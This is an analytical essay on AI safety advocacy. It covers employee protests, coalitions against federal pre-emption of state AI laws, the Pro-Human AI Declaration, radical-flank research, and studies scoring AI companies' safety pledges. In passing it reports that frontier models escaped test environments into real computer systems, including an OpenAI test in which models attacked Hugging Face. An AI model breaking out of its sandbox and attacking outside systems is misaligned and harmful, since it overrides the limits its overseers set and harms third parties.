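Google employees' 2018 campaign against Project Maven does best on all three tests. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter that April asking Google to leave the project, and in June the company said it would not renew the contract. A senior executive reportedly told staff that the backlash had been terrible for the company. Amazon and Microsoft, which then faced less pressure from their own employees, kept competing for Pentagon work.

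OpenAI's staff showed even more power in November 2023, after the board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned, and Altman was back within five days. The threat was believable because Microsoft had offered them jobs. But it's an awkward precedent for safety advocates, because the staff used their power against the board that was supposed to keep the company in check.

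A smaller letter in June 2024 probably achieved less than it seems. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to let staff criticise them and report dangers without fear of punishment. But OpenAI, like Google with its safety report, had acted before campaigners made their demand. In May, after the press revealed the terms, it had begun releasing former employees from agreements not to criticise it.

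### An Anthropic researcher resigns

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

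Amodei then publicly accepted most of Coxon's criticism and set out his plan for slowing AI development. As part of the plan he promised access for outside evaluators, as OpenAI also did. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) was already discussing his response and the plan on 13 September, five days after the resignation.

This is the strongest case on timing, and it is unusual for a chief executive to agree so openly with someone who has just quit in protest. But the companies were under other pressures too. Over the summer, models from both had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems, and both companies had paused some of their evaluations. Anthropic had recently said that it would "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Senator Bernie Sanders was promising a bill to pause AI development. Both companies were also preparing to go public, so they had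 reason to reassure investors.

A comparison with rivals can't separate these causes, because Anthropic and OpenAI were both the companies Coxon had criticised and the ones whose models had caused the summer's biggest scandals. The promise also doesn't match a demand, since the posts Fortune quotes contain warnings but no request for outside evaluators. Amodei's essay was long and detailed, so he may well have been working on it before Coxon resigned.

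The resignation most likely affected when Anthropic made its promise more than what it promised. Amodei wrote the terms himself in September 2026. A campaign can prepare a precise demand in advance, so that when a respected researcher quits, it can present the demand that week.

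## Building a coalition

Most AI safety groups have experts and donors but few members, so a legislator or an AI company can usually ignore any one of them. Unions and churches have many members but rarely know much about frontier AI. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, told Nguyen in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* that her union could have raised child safety by itself, but that lawmakers would get nervous only if other unions, religious groups and some allies from the other party joined in.

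### What partners bring and what they cost

| Partner | What it can bring | What it is likely to want |
|---|---|---|
| Unions | Members across the country, influence with Democrats | Bargaining rights, protection for jobs and copyright |
| Religious groups | Trusted local leaders, credibility with many Republicans | Limits on AI companions and on anything that displaces family life |
| Populist conservative media | An audience that will phone senators the same day, contacts in the White House | A fight with the big technology companies |
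| State officials | Legal authority, experience of enforcing AI laws | To keep their power to pass such laws |
| Foundations and wealthy donors | Money for staff and advertising | A say in strategy |
| AI companies | Technical knowledge, money | Rules that they can live with |

Each new partner makes the joint demand harder to agree on. The easiest way to settle an argument is to drop the disputed point or word it so loosely that everyone can sign. Decisions also take longer because a union or church has to consult its own leaders, which is a handicap when a clause can appear in a bill overnight. Partners may disagree about what to concede in a negotiation. Some will lose supporters, since plenty of progressives do not want their organisation's name next to Steve Bannon's.

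Partners rarely contribute equally. Heaney and Leifeld (2018), in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions*, argue that groups may contribute more to a coalition with links to both parties because they take those links as a sign that it will win. *Co-operation as currency*, a study of lobbying in five European countries, starts from the expectation that the costs and benefits of working together are unequal for partners that spend a lot and partners that spend little. AI safety groups are often the partners with money. They can pay for the meeting, but the other partners may then see the result as belonging to the AI safety groups.

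### Research on lobbying coalitions

Early studies found no link, or even a negative one, between lobbying in a coalition and getting results. Later research has looked at which kinds of coalition succeed. *When Diversity Works* (Junk 2019) examined 122 coalitions on 50 political issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom, and compared the mix of interests in each with whether it got the policy it wanted. Diverse coalitions were significantly more successful than narrow ones on issues that many advocates were lobbying on, but less successful on issues with few advocates.

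Junk's explanation is that politicians worry more about a backlash on a prominent issue, so they care more about broad support. Coalition members also have a stronger reason to put their quarrels aside on such an issue than on one that gets little public attention.

Most bills in the US Congress die because a committee never takes them up. The political scientist Geoff Lorenz studied which bills committees consider, using records of which organisations had publicly supported or opposed more than 4,700 bills between 2005 and 2014. Committees were more likely to consider a bill if its supporters came from many different industries and causes. Larger coalitions tended to do worse than smaller ones, other things being equal, and supporters' campaign donations made no detectable difference. The study appeared in print in the *Journal of Politics* in 2020, and Lorenz describes it in LegBranch's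 *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*.

Lorenz thinks busy committee chairs treat a diverse group of supporters as a sign that a bill can pass. The link was stronger when the two parties shared control of the government, which makes bills harder to pass. If so, a fifth AI safety group would add very little to a coalition that already has four, while a farmers' association might add a lot.

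Neither study can show that diversity caused the success. Diverse groups may support a bill because it already looks likely to pass, or because its sponsor asked them to. Junk counts a coalition as successful when the policy outcome matches what it wanted, which can happen even if policymakers ignored the coalition. Lorenz measured whether a committee considered a bill, and many bills that get that far still fail. His result on donations covers contributions from political action committees, and the law limits what those committees can give to candidates. The result therefore offers little reassurance to someone facing a super PAC, a type of political fund that can spend unlimited amounts as long as it does not coordinate with a candidate.

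I still expect the difference between loud and quiet issues to matter a good deal for AI. Whether states may regulate AI at all is now a loud issue, but what an auditor should count as a failed test is a quiet one that a few specialists will probably settle better than an alliance of teachers, pastors and podcasters.

### The fight over federal pre-emption

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill, which contained a clause that would have blocked state AI laws for ten years. One Republican who voted for it, Marjorie Taylor Greene, later admitted she had not known the clause was there. Supporters of the clause argued that companies should not have to follow 50 different sets of rules, and that Congress needed time to write a single set. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) describes the clause as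 the top priority for major technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta. The Chamber of Commerce also supported it, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2025).

Opposition to the AI moratorium was unusually broad. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Maria Cantwell, the committee's leading Democrat, counted 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress among the opponents. The Markup (2025) reported that the few Republicans who broke with their party argued the moratorium would endanger jobs, infringe on states' rights and let deepfake videos spread.

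AI safety advocates did much of the organising. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for AI safety laws, helped bring together more than 130 advocacy groups and a separate coalition of 260 state legislators. It also helped collect over 25,000 petitions from voters. The progressive group Demand Progress says its campaigns led more than 100,000 people to warn Congress about reckless AI policies, and it worked with Encode and the Tech Oversight Project to track how members voted.

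These groups did not have to agree on how to regulate AI. Some wanted to protect children from chatbots or musicians from cloned voices, and others feared human extinction. All of them wanted states to be free to act while Congress did nothing, and they only had to stop a clause, which is much easier than passing one.

They still nearly lost when, on the last weekend of June, Senator Marsha Blackburn, the clause's best-known Republican critic, made a deal with its main sponsor, Senator Ted Cruz. The ban would last five years instead of ten and exempt certain state laws, as Inside Privacy reported. Nguyen reconstructs what happened next in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*. On Monday morning, the conservative lawyer Mike Davis phoned Bannon and asked for an hour of his show, *War Room*, to attack the compromise. Bannon's audience started calling senators, and Davis put the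 total at 9,000 contacts from 3,000 people. He also urged Trump's staff to keep the president from endorsing the ban.

Blackburn withdrew from the deal that evening and filed an amendment with Cantwell to delete the clause. The Republicans Josh Hawley and Rand Paul already opposed it, so the Senate was split about 50–50 until Susan Collins, another Republican, joined them. Trump said nothing. Around 4 a.m. on 1 July, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the clause, with Cruz voting against his own proposal.

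The win was much harder than the vote makes it look. On the Monday morning, the clause had seemed to have enough votes to pass. Once it was going to lose anyway, Republican senators had little reason to go on record in favour of it.

Republican staff, conservative lobbyists and a lobbyist at the Future of Life Institute gave Bannon and Davis all the credit. Blackburn's office disputes that Bannon talked her out of the deal. I think the larger coalition still helped, because the governors and attorneys general had spent weeks making it respectable for a Republican to vote no. But the last step seems to have needed people whom Blackburn and the White House would listen to. Although Demand Progress had mobilised over 30 times as many people as *War Room*, a Republican senator had less reason to fear most of them.

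### Later attempts at pre-emption

Republican leaders tried again that autumn to block state AI laws through the annual defence bill, this time with Trump's public support. In early December 2025 the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the bill was not the best place for the measure. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* credits the defeat to child-safety groups, Trump supporters such as Bannon, AI safety advocates and left-wingers such as Bernie Sanders, who all opposed blocking state rules without a strong federal alternative. The article *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* correctly predicted that Trump would turn to an executive order, which he signed later that month.

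Supporters of pre-emption have since offered more in return for it. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill. It would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Unions and consumer advocates objected, and House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group that thought the bill did too little about advanced AI.

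In September, Senate negotiators went further with a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would still override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By the end of the month the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, doubted that senators could introduce a bill before the midterm elections. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the election results could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

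This is good news for AI safety groups, but it could break up the coalition. A group that cares mainly about catastrophic risk might gladly give up state laws in exchange for a federal power to block dangerous models. A parents' group that has just won a state law on chatbots would lose that law and get little in return. The partners have avoided this argument because every offer so far has been bad or has failed to advance. They would do better to agree privately now on which state laws any deal must leave alone than to argue about it publicly on the night of a vote.

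### Industry-funded opponents

The companies and investors who lost these fights have organised too. The best-known group is Leading the Future, a network of political funds that started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It copied the strategy of the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC had spent heavily in the 2024 elections to defeat critics and help supporters. Meta set up its own political funds.

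Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Beating one candidate changes one vote, but it may lead legislators elsewhere to decide that an AI bill isn't worth the trouble. Such a fund can attack a candidate over whatever local voters dislike most, without mentioning AI in its advertisements.

An affiliated organisation under Nathan Leamer campaigns for a national framework to replace state laws. Transformer noted that by the end of the defence bill fight, Leamer was endorsing a framework that his side would have considered far too expansive six months earlier. So these groups' positions can be changed, at least on what they are prepared to offer.

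Charities cannot easily counter this spending because American law bars them from supporting or opposing candidates. The Future of Life Institute budgeted up to $8 million for advertisements in five states in 2026, but it could not use them to tell people how to vote. Other groups can. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, helped found a rival network, Public First, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to one of its groups. The safety side therefore has an AI company among its biggest political donors, which reassures some of its members and alarms others.

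### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute tried to find out what a mix of people similar to the coalition against pre-emption supported, rather than what they opposed. It invited about 90 people to a hotel in New Orleans without telling them who else was coming. Its page for the meeting lists people from the Heritage Foundation, the American Civil Liberties Union, the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, the Progressive Democrats of America and PauseAI US, among many others.

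*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), published on 4 March, has 33 principles under five headings. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) names the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Institute for Family Studies among the first supporters. NBC News' *Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech* reports that organisers had drafted the text at several meetings before the one in New Orleans. The people in New Orleans were therefore ratifying an existing draft, and at least 94% of them approved each principle.

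Some of the principles are strong. One would prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Another would impose criminal penalties on executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. Joe Allen, a former *War Room* correspondent who took part, was surprised at how quickly everyone agreed.

The declaration's omissions are more revealing. In a supplement published alongside it, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, an arm of America's largest union federation, asked for stronger labour rights, wider collective bargaining, copyright protection and a voice for workers in AI research. None of these is in the declaration, which also does not address racial or other discrimination by AI systems, or whether federal law should override state law. Allen remembered agreement that AI alone should not run lethal autonomous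 weapons, but the only weapons the published text mentions are weapons of mass destruction.

The signers agreed to demand large sacrifices from AI companies, which had no part in the agreement, but the document omits issues on which a union and a conservative think tank would have had to compromise with each other, such as collective bargaining. Disagreement may not explain every omission, since a short document has to leave things out.

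The wording also made agreement easier. Signatories "agree with the spirit of" the principles, and only the institute's name is on the preamble. The principles set no dates and do not specify who would judge whether scientists agree. According to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), 908 people and 313 organisations have now signed, including Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division and announced a superintelligence team there in November 2025. He presumably considers the team compatible with the principles, but a text that both he and PauseAI's allies can support will not resolve many disagreements about what Microsoft should do.

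The institute also commissioned a poll of 1,004 likely voters, in which 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. In the headline question, 80% preferred keeping humans in charge with strong oversight, and 10% preferred fast, lightly regulated development. The wording makes the first option sound much more sensible. The poll is decent evidence that the principles do not offend either party's voters, but not that anyone would change their vote over them.

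The declaration is therefore weak as a list of demands, but it may have been worthwhile as a way of introducing people to each other, because a union lobbyist who has already met the evangelicals can call them when the next pre-emption clause is proposed. A separate body, the Pro-Human AI Coalition, now has a steering committee and more than 50 member organisations, with the institute's Anthony Aguirre among its founders. One of its tasks is to coordinate policy work at state, federal and international level.

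### Team Human

Team Human, a petition that appeared in October 2026, asks much less of its supporters. They sign a two-sentence statement saying that AI is moving faster than our ability to control it and calling for "a global slowdown through international agreements". Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* promises that the Center for AI Safety will deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

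YouTubers recruit signers for the petition. Those who have joined say they have more than 300 million subscribers between them, including Mark Rober's 83 million. Many people subscribe to several of these channels, and not every subscriber will sign, so the figure shows at most how many people might hear about the petition. The creators did not all join by chance; the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) had already described safety groups recruiting people who normally made videos about romance novels or tech tips.

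The creators' reasons vary a lot. One signed because of the Hugging Face attack, another to protect the environment and a third to fight misinformation. The petition can include all of them because they only have to agree on a slowdown. But a legislator does not know which of them would be satisfied by, say, an audit law, and clicking a button is so easy that a signature is weak evidence of how anyone will vote.

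Team Human asks for a postal code so it can send each signature to the signer's own representative. This is probably its best feature. Bannon's 3,000 callers were useful because they were calling their own senators when the senators had to decide. A very large petition that arrives when no decision is pending may achieve less.

### Radical groups and moderate ones

Groups that agree about the danger can still damage each other. Protesters who glue themselves to a road might turn the public against a think tank that wants audits, or they might make the think tank look reasonable. The sociologist Herbert Haines, who popularised the idea of a radical flank effect in the 1980s, found that donations to moderate American civil rights organisations rose in the 1960s as more militant ones became prominent.

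In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and a second group in the same movement. The researchers kept the description of the moderate group the same and varied how radical the second group was in its tactics and in its aims.

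People supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics, such as property destruction or violence. The moderates looked less extreme by comparison, so people identified with them more. Radical aims did not have this effect.

Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. For *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024), Markus Ostarek, Simpson and two colleagues surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, London's orbital motorway, in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and it rose more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. But the change was small, the study had no comparison group, and a United Nations climate summit was in the news the same week.

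A movement can also become less popular as a whole. In Germany, the research organisation More in Common found that support for the climate movement fell from 68% in 2021 to 34% in 2023. The group Last Generation was blocking roads during that period, but energy prices also soared, so the blockades may not account for the whole decline.

The more radical AI safety groups, such as PauseAI and ControlAI, have mostly combined radical aims with lawful tactics. If the experiments are right, neither the aims nor the tactics do much to make moderate groups more popular. These groups may help in another way, because a legislator who has just heard a request for a ban might see compulsory audits as a compromise. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg measured how the public felt about a group, so they did not test whether this kind of bargaining works.

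The experimental results don't justify property damage. Participants read a clear description of two separate groups, whereas most people have never heard of any AI safety organisation and would probably blame all of them for what one did. The churches and unions in a coalition would probably leave. Even on the most favourable reading, moderates would gain a few points in a poll while someone else got a criminal record or was injured. A moderate group can say in advance that it opposes violence and has no part in planning illegal protests. It then doesn't have to denounce every group that asks for more than it does.

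### Working with companies or against them

Safety advocates argue about how to deal with AI companies at least as much as they argue about protest. The Future of Life Institute has tried both including the industry and excluding it. Its 2017 conference at Asilomar in California produced 23 principles, which Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported. The institute invited nobody from the industry to its New Orleans meeting. Emilia Javorsky, one of its directors, told Nguyen that this was deliberate, because she had seen corporate interests dominate other events.

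Critics call this capture, meaning that people who set out to influence a company end up serving its interests. This can happen without bribery. An evaluator who needs early access to the next model has a reason to soften criticism, and a researcher who may want a job at Anthropic has a reason not to call it reckless. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work, promised OpenAI $30 million, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. He now works at Anthropic. He may have had excellent reasons each time, but PauseAI's supporters can fairly ask how hard people with such careers will press their former and future colleagues.

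Companies gain from working with safety advocates even if the advocates remain honest. A developer can tell a legislator that it already works with leading safety experts, much as chemical companies could point to Responsible Care.

Advocates who work with companies reply that outsiders cannot write good rules about systems they haven't seen. METR is their best example. Under its earlier name, ARC Evals, it helped develop the if-then safety framework before Anthropic became the first company to adopt one, and the idea later appeared in California and New York law. A protest could hardly have produced a list of dangerous abilities and the safeguards for each. Companies can also be useful allies against other companies, as Anthropic's $20 million shows.

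I find this reply convincing about the details of company policies, but much less so about commitments that require a company to make sacrifices. METR used its access to help shape the frameworks, but it could not make Anthropic keep the pause clause once the company thought it would have to give up too much to do so. Executives made the September 2026 promises of access under heavy public pressure, after three years in which friendly relations alone had not produced them. Outsiders with legal power can also influence the details, as two state attorneys general did when they negotiated conditions for OpenAI's restructuring in 2025.

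Groups that work with companies and groups that criticise them need each other, as they did in the egg campaigns. Their cooperation stops working if a group on the inside publicly vouches for a company that others are criticising, or accepts a weak promise that the company can then use against everyone else. The inside group can reduce this risk by talking to the critics before it announces a deal.

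A group can also protect itself from capture in ways that outsiders can check. METR does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, though it depends on them for access to models. A group could go further by refusing any contract that lets a company stop it from publishing, and by disclosing which staff have worked for developers or own shares in them. The best sign of independence is a published finding that a company plainly disliked. Partners should question a group that has had access for years and has never published one.

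## Checking whether companies keep their pledges

Most AI pledges don't provide for an inspector, so outsiders have to judge compliance from what the companies publish. The most detailed attempt is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scored the sixteen companies that signed the Biden administration's pledges. On average, the companies had published evidence that they had done about half of what they promised.

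### How the scoring works

The White House text contains eight commitments, on subjects such as testing models, sharing information and watermarking AI-made images. Wang and colleagues turned them into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a phrase from the text. A company got a point if its own documents showed that it had done what the phrase described. The researchers ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis, and stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024.

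Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest. The researchers put much of the disagreement down to the vague wording of the pledges.

OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest with 13%. The journal abstract of Wang and colleagues' paper gives an average of 52%, though other versions give 53% or 54%. All sixteen companies got the point for reporting what their models can do, which also helps promote the models, but none got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

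### Scoring the protection of model weights

Companies did worst on their promise to protect model weights from theft. The average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. There were three questions:

1. Does the company keep its weights in a secure environment? General cloud security does not count.
2. Does it have a programme for detecting threats from its own staff?
3. Does it let only the people who need the weights for their jobs use them? Restricting access to code or data does not count.

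Anthropic got the first point for describing specific protections for its weights, such as controls that require two people to act together. It got the second because its Responsible Scaling Policy mentioned an insider risk programme. It missed the third because the policy discussed tools for managing access but did not specifically mention access to weights. Two points out of three gave it a score of 67%.

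OpenAI also scored 67%, but for a different pair of answers. It described secure research environments and an internal service that controls who can reach the weights, but the researchers found no evidence of an insider threat programme. Salesforce sells insider threat detection to other companies, but it scored zero because the researchers found no evidence that it used such a service to protect its own AI.

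The sixteen companies earned eight of 48 possible points, or 17%, if Palantir, which does not seem to develop frontier models, is counted as zero. The study's detailed tables instead give Palantir all three of its points by default, which raises the average to 23%. The other companies' 37 zeros mean only that the researchers found no adequate evidence. Meta was one of the companies with no points. Its model in the study, Llama 3.3, was free for anyone to download, so theft mattered much less for it than for OpenAI's, though Meta could still have protected the weights before release.

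Companies scored best on watermarking, averaging 92%, partly because those that make no images or audio got full marks automatically. Anthropic, for example, got four of its 24 points this way. The eight companies that make images or audio averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

A campaign that publishes its own scores should therefore use separate marks for broken promises, lack of evidence, and promises that do not apply to the company. Otherwise, a journalist may report that 11 companies left their models unprotected, which nobody has shown.

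### Earlier and later signers

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Apple, which scored 13%, had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the gap between the first two groups arose because the promises suited the first group's business better, although it resembles the adverse selection that affected Responsible Care. Most of the July signers were training leading models, while the September group included Adobe, Salesforce and Palantir. Inflection, which signed in July, scored only 37%, while the other six July signers averaged 74%.

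Those six were also the only members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Membership alone earned a company two of the 30 available points, for sharing information with other companies and for joining a forum that shares information about risks. Those two points account for up to 7 of the 30 percentage points between the six and the September signers.

The study does not show that signing changed anything, because a company got the same point whether it began a practice because of the pledge or would have adopted it anyway. Wang and colleagues suggest that signers publish a report after six months on what they did for each commitment. A report on what the company was doing when it signed would be just as useful.

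### Careful companies and talkative ones

A score based on public documents measures what a company discloses. A developer that guards its model weights well but publishes nothing about it could score zero, while one with mediocre security could score 67% by describing it at length. The silence may even be justified, because a detailed account of a developer's defences could help a thief.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and also concede that only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. They reply that each of the three points on weights went to at least one company, so a company can evidently reveal something without putting its models at risk. That is a good argument for more disclosure, but a low score is still not evidence of poor security.

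High scores can mislead too. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, largely because of a document about its o1 model. But OpenAI had reportedly rushed another model, GPT-4o, through internal testing in a week. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* quotes a whistleblower who told the Washington Post that staff planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. Under the study's rules, a press report like this could not lower OpenAI's score.

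People can disagree even about what the documents show. Wang and colleagues cited a 2023 document when they gave OpenAI a point for extending its bug bounty, which rewards outsiders who report flaws, to problems with its models. But a year after the pledges, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman told Transformer that the programme excluded such problems. He also thought most companies were technically meeting most of their commitments, because the wording was so loose that even a bounty with large gaps arguably complied.

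### Who delivered on the Seoul pledge

The Seoul pledge is easier to check, because its signers had to publish a safety framework by February 2025. Four more companies later joined the original sixteen. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from early 2025, shows who had delivered:

| | Original signers | Later signers |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI (a draft) | Magic, Nvidia |
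| Published something else | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) | |
| Published nothing | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

Ten of the original sixteen companies had published a framework. But The Midas Project (2025) announced on 19 February that ten of the same sixteen had not fully kept the promise. The two counts overlap because METR listed the documents without endorsing them, while the Midas Project also judged their contents. It counted Meta and xAI among the failures even though both had published something. It gave six companies an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

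A company can meet the deadline with a document that commits it to very little. Signers had agreed in Seoul to set thresholds for severe risks. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), three of the twelve frameworks, from Naver, Cohere and Nvidia, contain no thresholds based on a model's capabilities. Cohere's focuses on malware, child sexual exploitation, discrimination and insecure code, which are serious problems but not the catastrophes that the Seoul promise was mainly about. In its framework, Meta promised protection against theft only as far as was commercially practicable.

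*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) applies a more demanding test to the same twelve companies, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. This takes far more work than checking whether a web page exists, and companies can dispute the judgements involved. A campaign needs both kinds of check, because a missing document is the easiest failure to prove but a weak one may be more dangerous.

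The number of published frameworks then stopped growing. METR counted twelve in March 2025 and again that December. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had not published one by June 2026, nearly sixteen months after the deadline. The index lists the frameworks of Anthropic and Meta as substantially implemented, and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. Anthropic's status comes from the company's own answer to a survey.

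### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The index covers much more than pledges. The Summer 2026 edition, the fourth, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains:

- **Risk assessment:** how companies test their current models, and whether outsiders take part
- **Current harms:** results on safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents and military use
- **Safety frameworks:** how companies identify and manage severe risks
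- **Existential safety:** plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities
- **Governance and accountability:** company structure and protection for whistleblowers
- **Information sharing:** openness about models, incidents and lobbying, and participation in voluntary schemes

The institute gathered the evidence, including survey answers from five of the nine companies. Seven outside experts then assigned the grades. They include Robert Trager of Oxford, Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Each graded the domains that suited their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

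| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Summer score (A = 4.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

Small changes in these grades mean little. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed one by 0.02, and Meta reached a D+ by the same margin. The differences between domains are more informative. No company scored above a D+ for existential safety. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got their best grade for information sharing, so companies also get credit in the index for what they disclose.

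The Future of Life Institute admits that it cannot check whether companies' statements are true. Its ranking also leaves out how well companies protect their model weights, because they disclose too little about it. Wang and colleagues gave companies a zero for this lack of disclosure. A zero at least gives companies a reason to disclose more, whereas a developer with terrible security could still lead a ranking that leaves the subject out.

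The institute's six indicators for risk assessment also don't cover how securely a company runs its tests. Using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, the institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because it tested for a wide range of dangers and used a variety of outside testers. The gap became clear in July, when OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped during a test and attacked Hugging Face.

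### Graders who are also campaigners

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI, and that several of its reviewers share its fears. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, which helped fight federal pre-emption of state AI laws. Another, David Krueger, initiated the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. People who want stricter laws have something to gain when companies' voluntary efforts look poor.

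Some indicators also measure agreement with the campaigners. One records whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, which is close to a demand in the institute's own Pro-Human AI Declaration. Another records whether the company answered the institute's survey. A company could reasonably decline to do either and still run its models safely.

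These are only two of the 37 indicators. The institute publishes the evidence it gives its reviewers, so a sceptic can grade the companies again. But it keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether one harsh reviewer lowered a company's grade.

The Wang study is a useful check because university researchers wrote it and used the White House's own words as their criteria. Of the four companies that appear in both studies, Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places in each, in opposite orders, followed by Google and then Meta. This suggests that the reviewers' views affect how low the grades are more than how the companies rank. The ranking could still be wrong, since both studies depend heavily on what companies disclose.

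Mistral made a different complaint, telling Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add the safety controls they need. That is a fair objection to some indicators, such as the one on preventing users from removing a model's safeguards, but it does not explain why Mistral has not published the framework it promised in Seoul.

### Whether scores change what companies do

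Meta offers the best evidence that safety ratings change what companies do. It rose from sixth place to fourth between the two latest editions of the Future of Life Institute's safety index, after publishing a more detailed framework and doing more internal and external testing. But Meta may have been preparing for legal requirements, since the institute notes that Meta and its rivals updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe.

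xAI faced the same index and much of the same law, and it fell from fourth to seventh. Part of the fall may come from changes in the index. The summer edition added indicators on serious incidents and military use, and the reviewers criticised xAI severely because people had used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of real people, including children. xAI also failed to answer the survey for the first time. Whatever the exact cause, the prospect of a bad grade did not keep xAI cooperating.

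Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions. He said that hardly any companies were interested at first and that more than half now take part. Answering questions is progress, but it takes much less effort than changing how a company tests its models. The four highest-ranked companies all weakened their promises to pause while the institute was grading them.

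The record on the Seoul pledges is even more discouraging. METR and the Midas Project both drew attention to the companies that had missed the deadline, but Mistral and Zhipu, the companies furthest behind, still published nothing, perhaps because their customers do not choose models based on the developer's safety record.

Scores may work better when other people use them. Wang and colleagues cite Kogen's 2024 study of an index that rates technology and telecommunications companies on human rights. Kogen drew on interviews with companies and civil society groups and found that the index gave social movements clear and newsworthy information. Large customers could also use scores the way the Amazon soy traders used their blacklist, by refusing to buy from any developer that has not published a framework or has failed an outside check of its framework.

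### What evaluators could learn from inside

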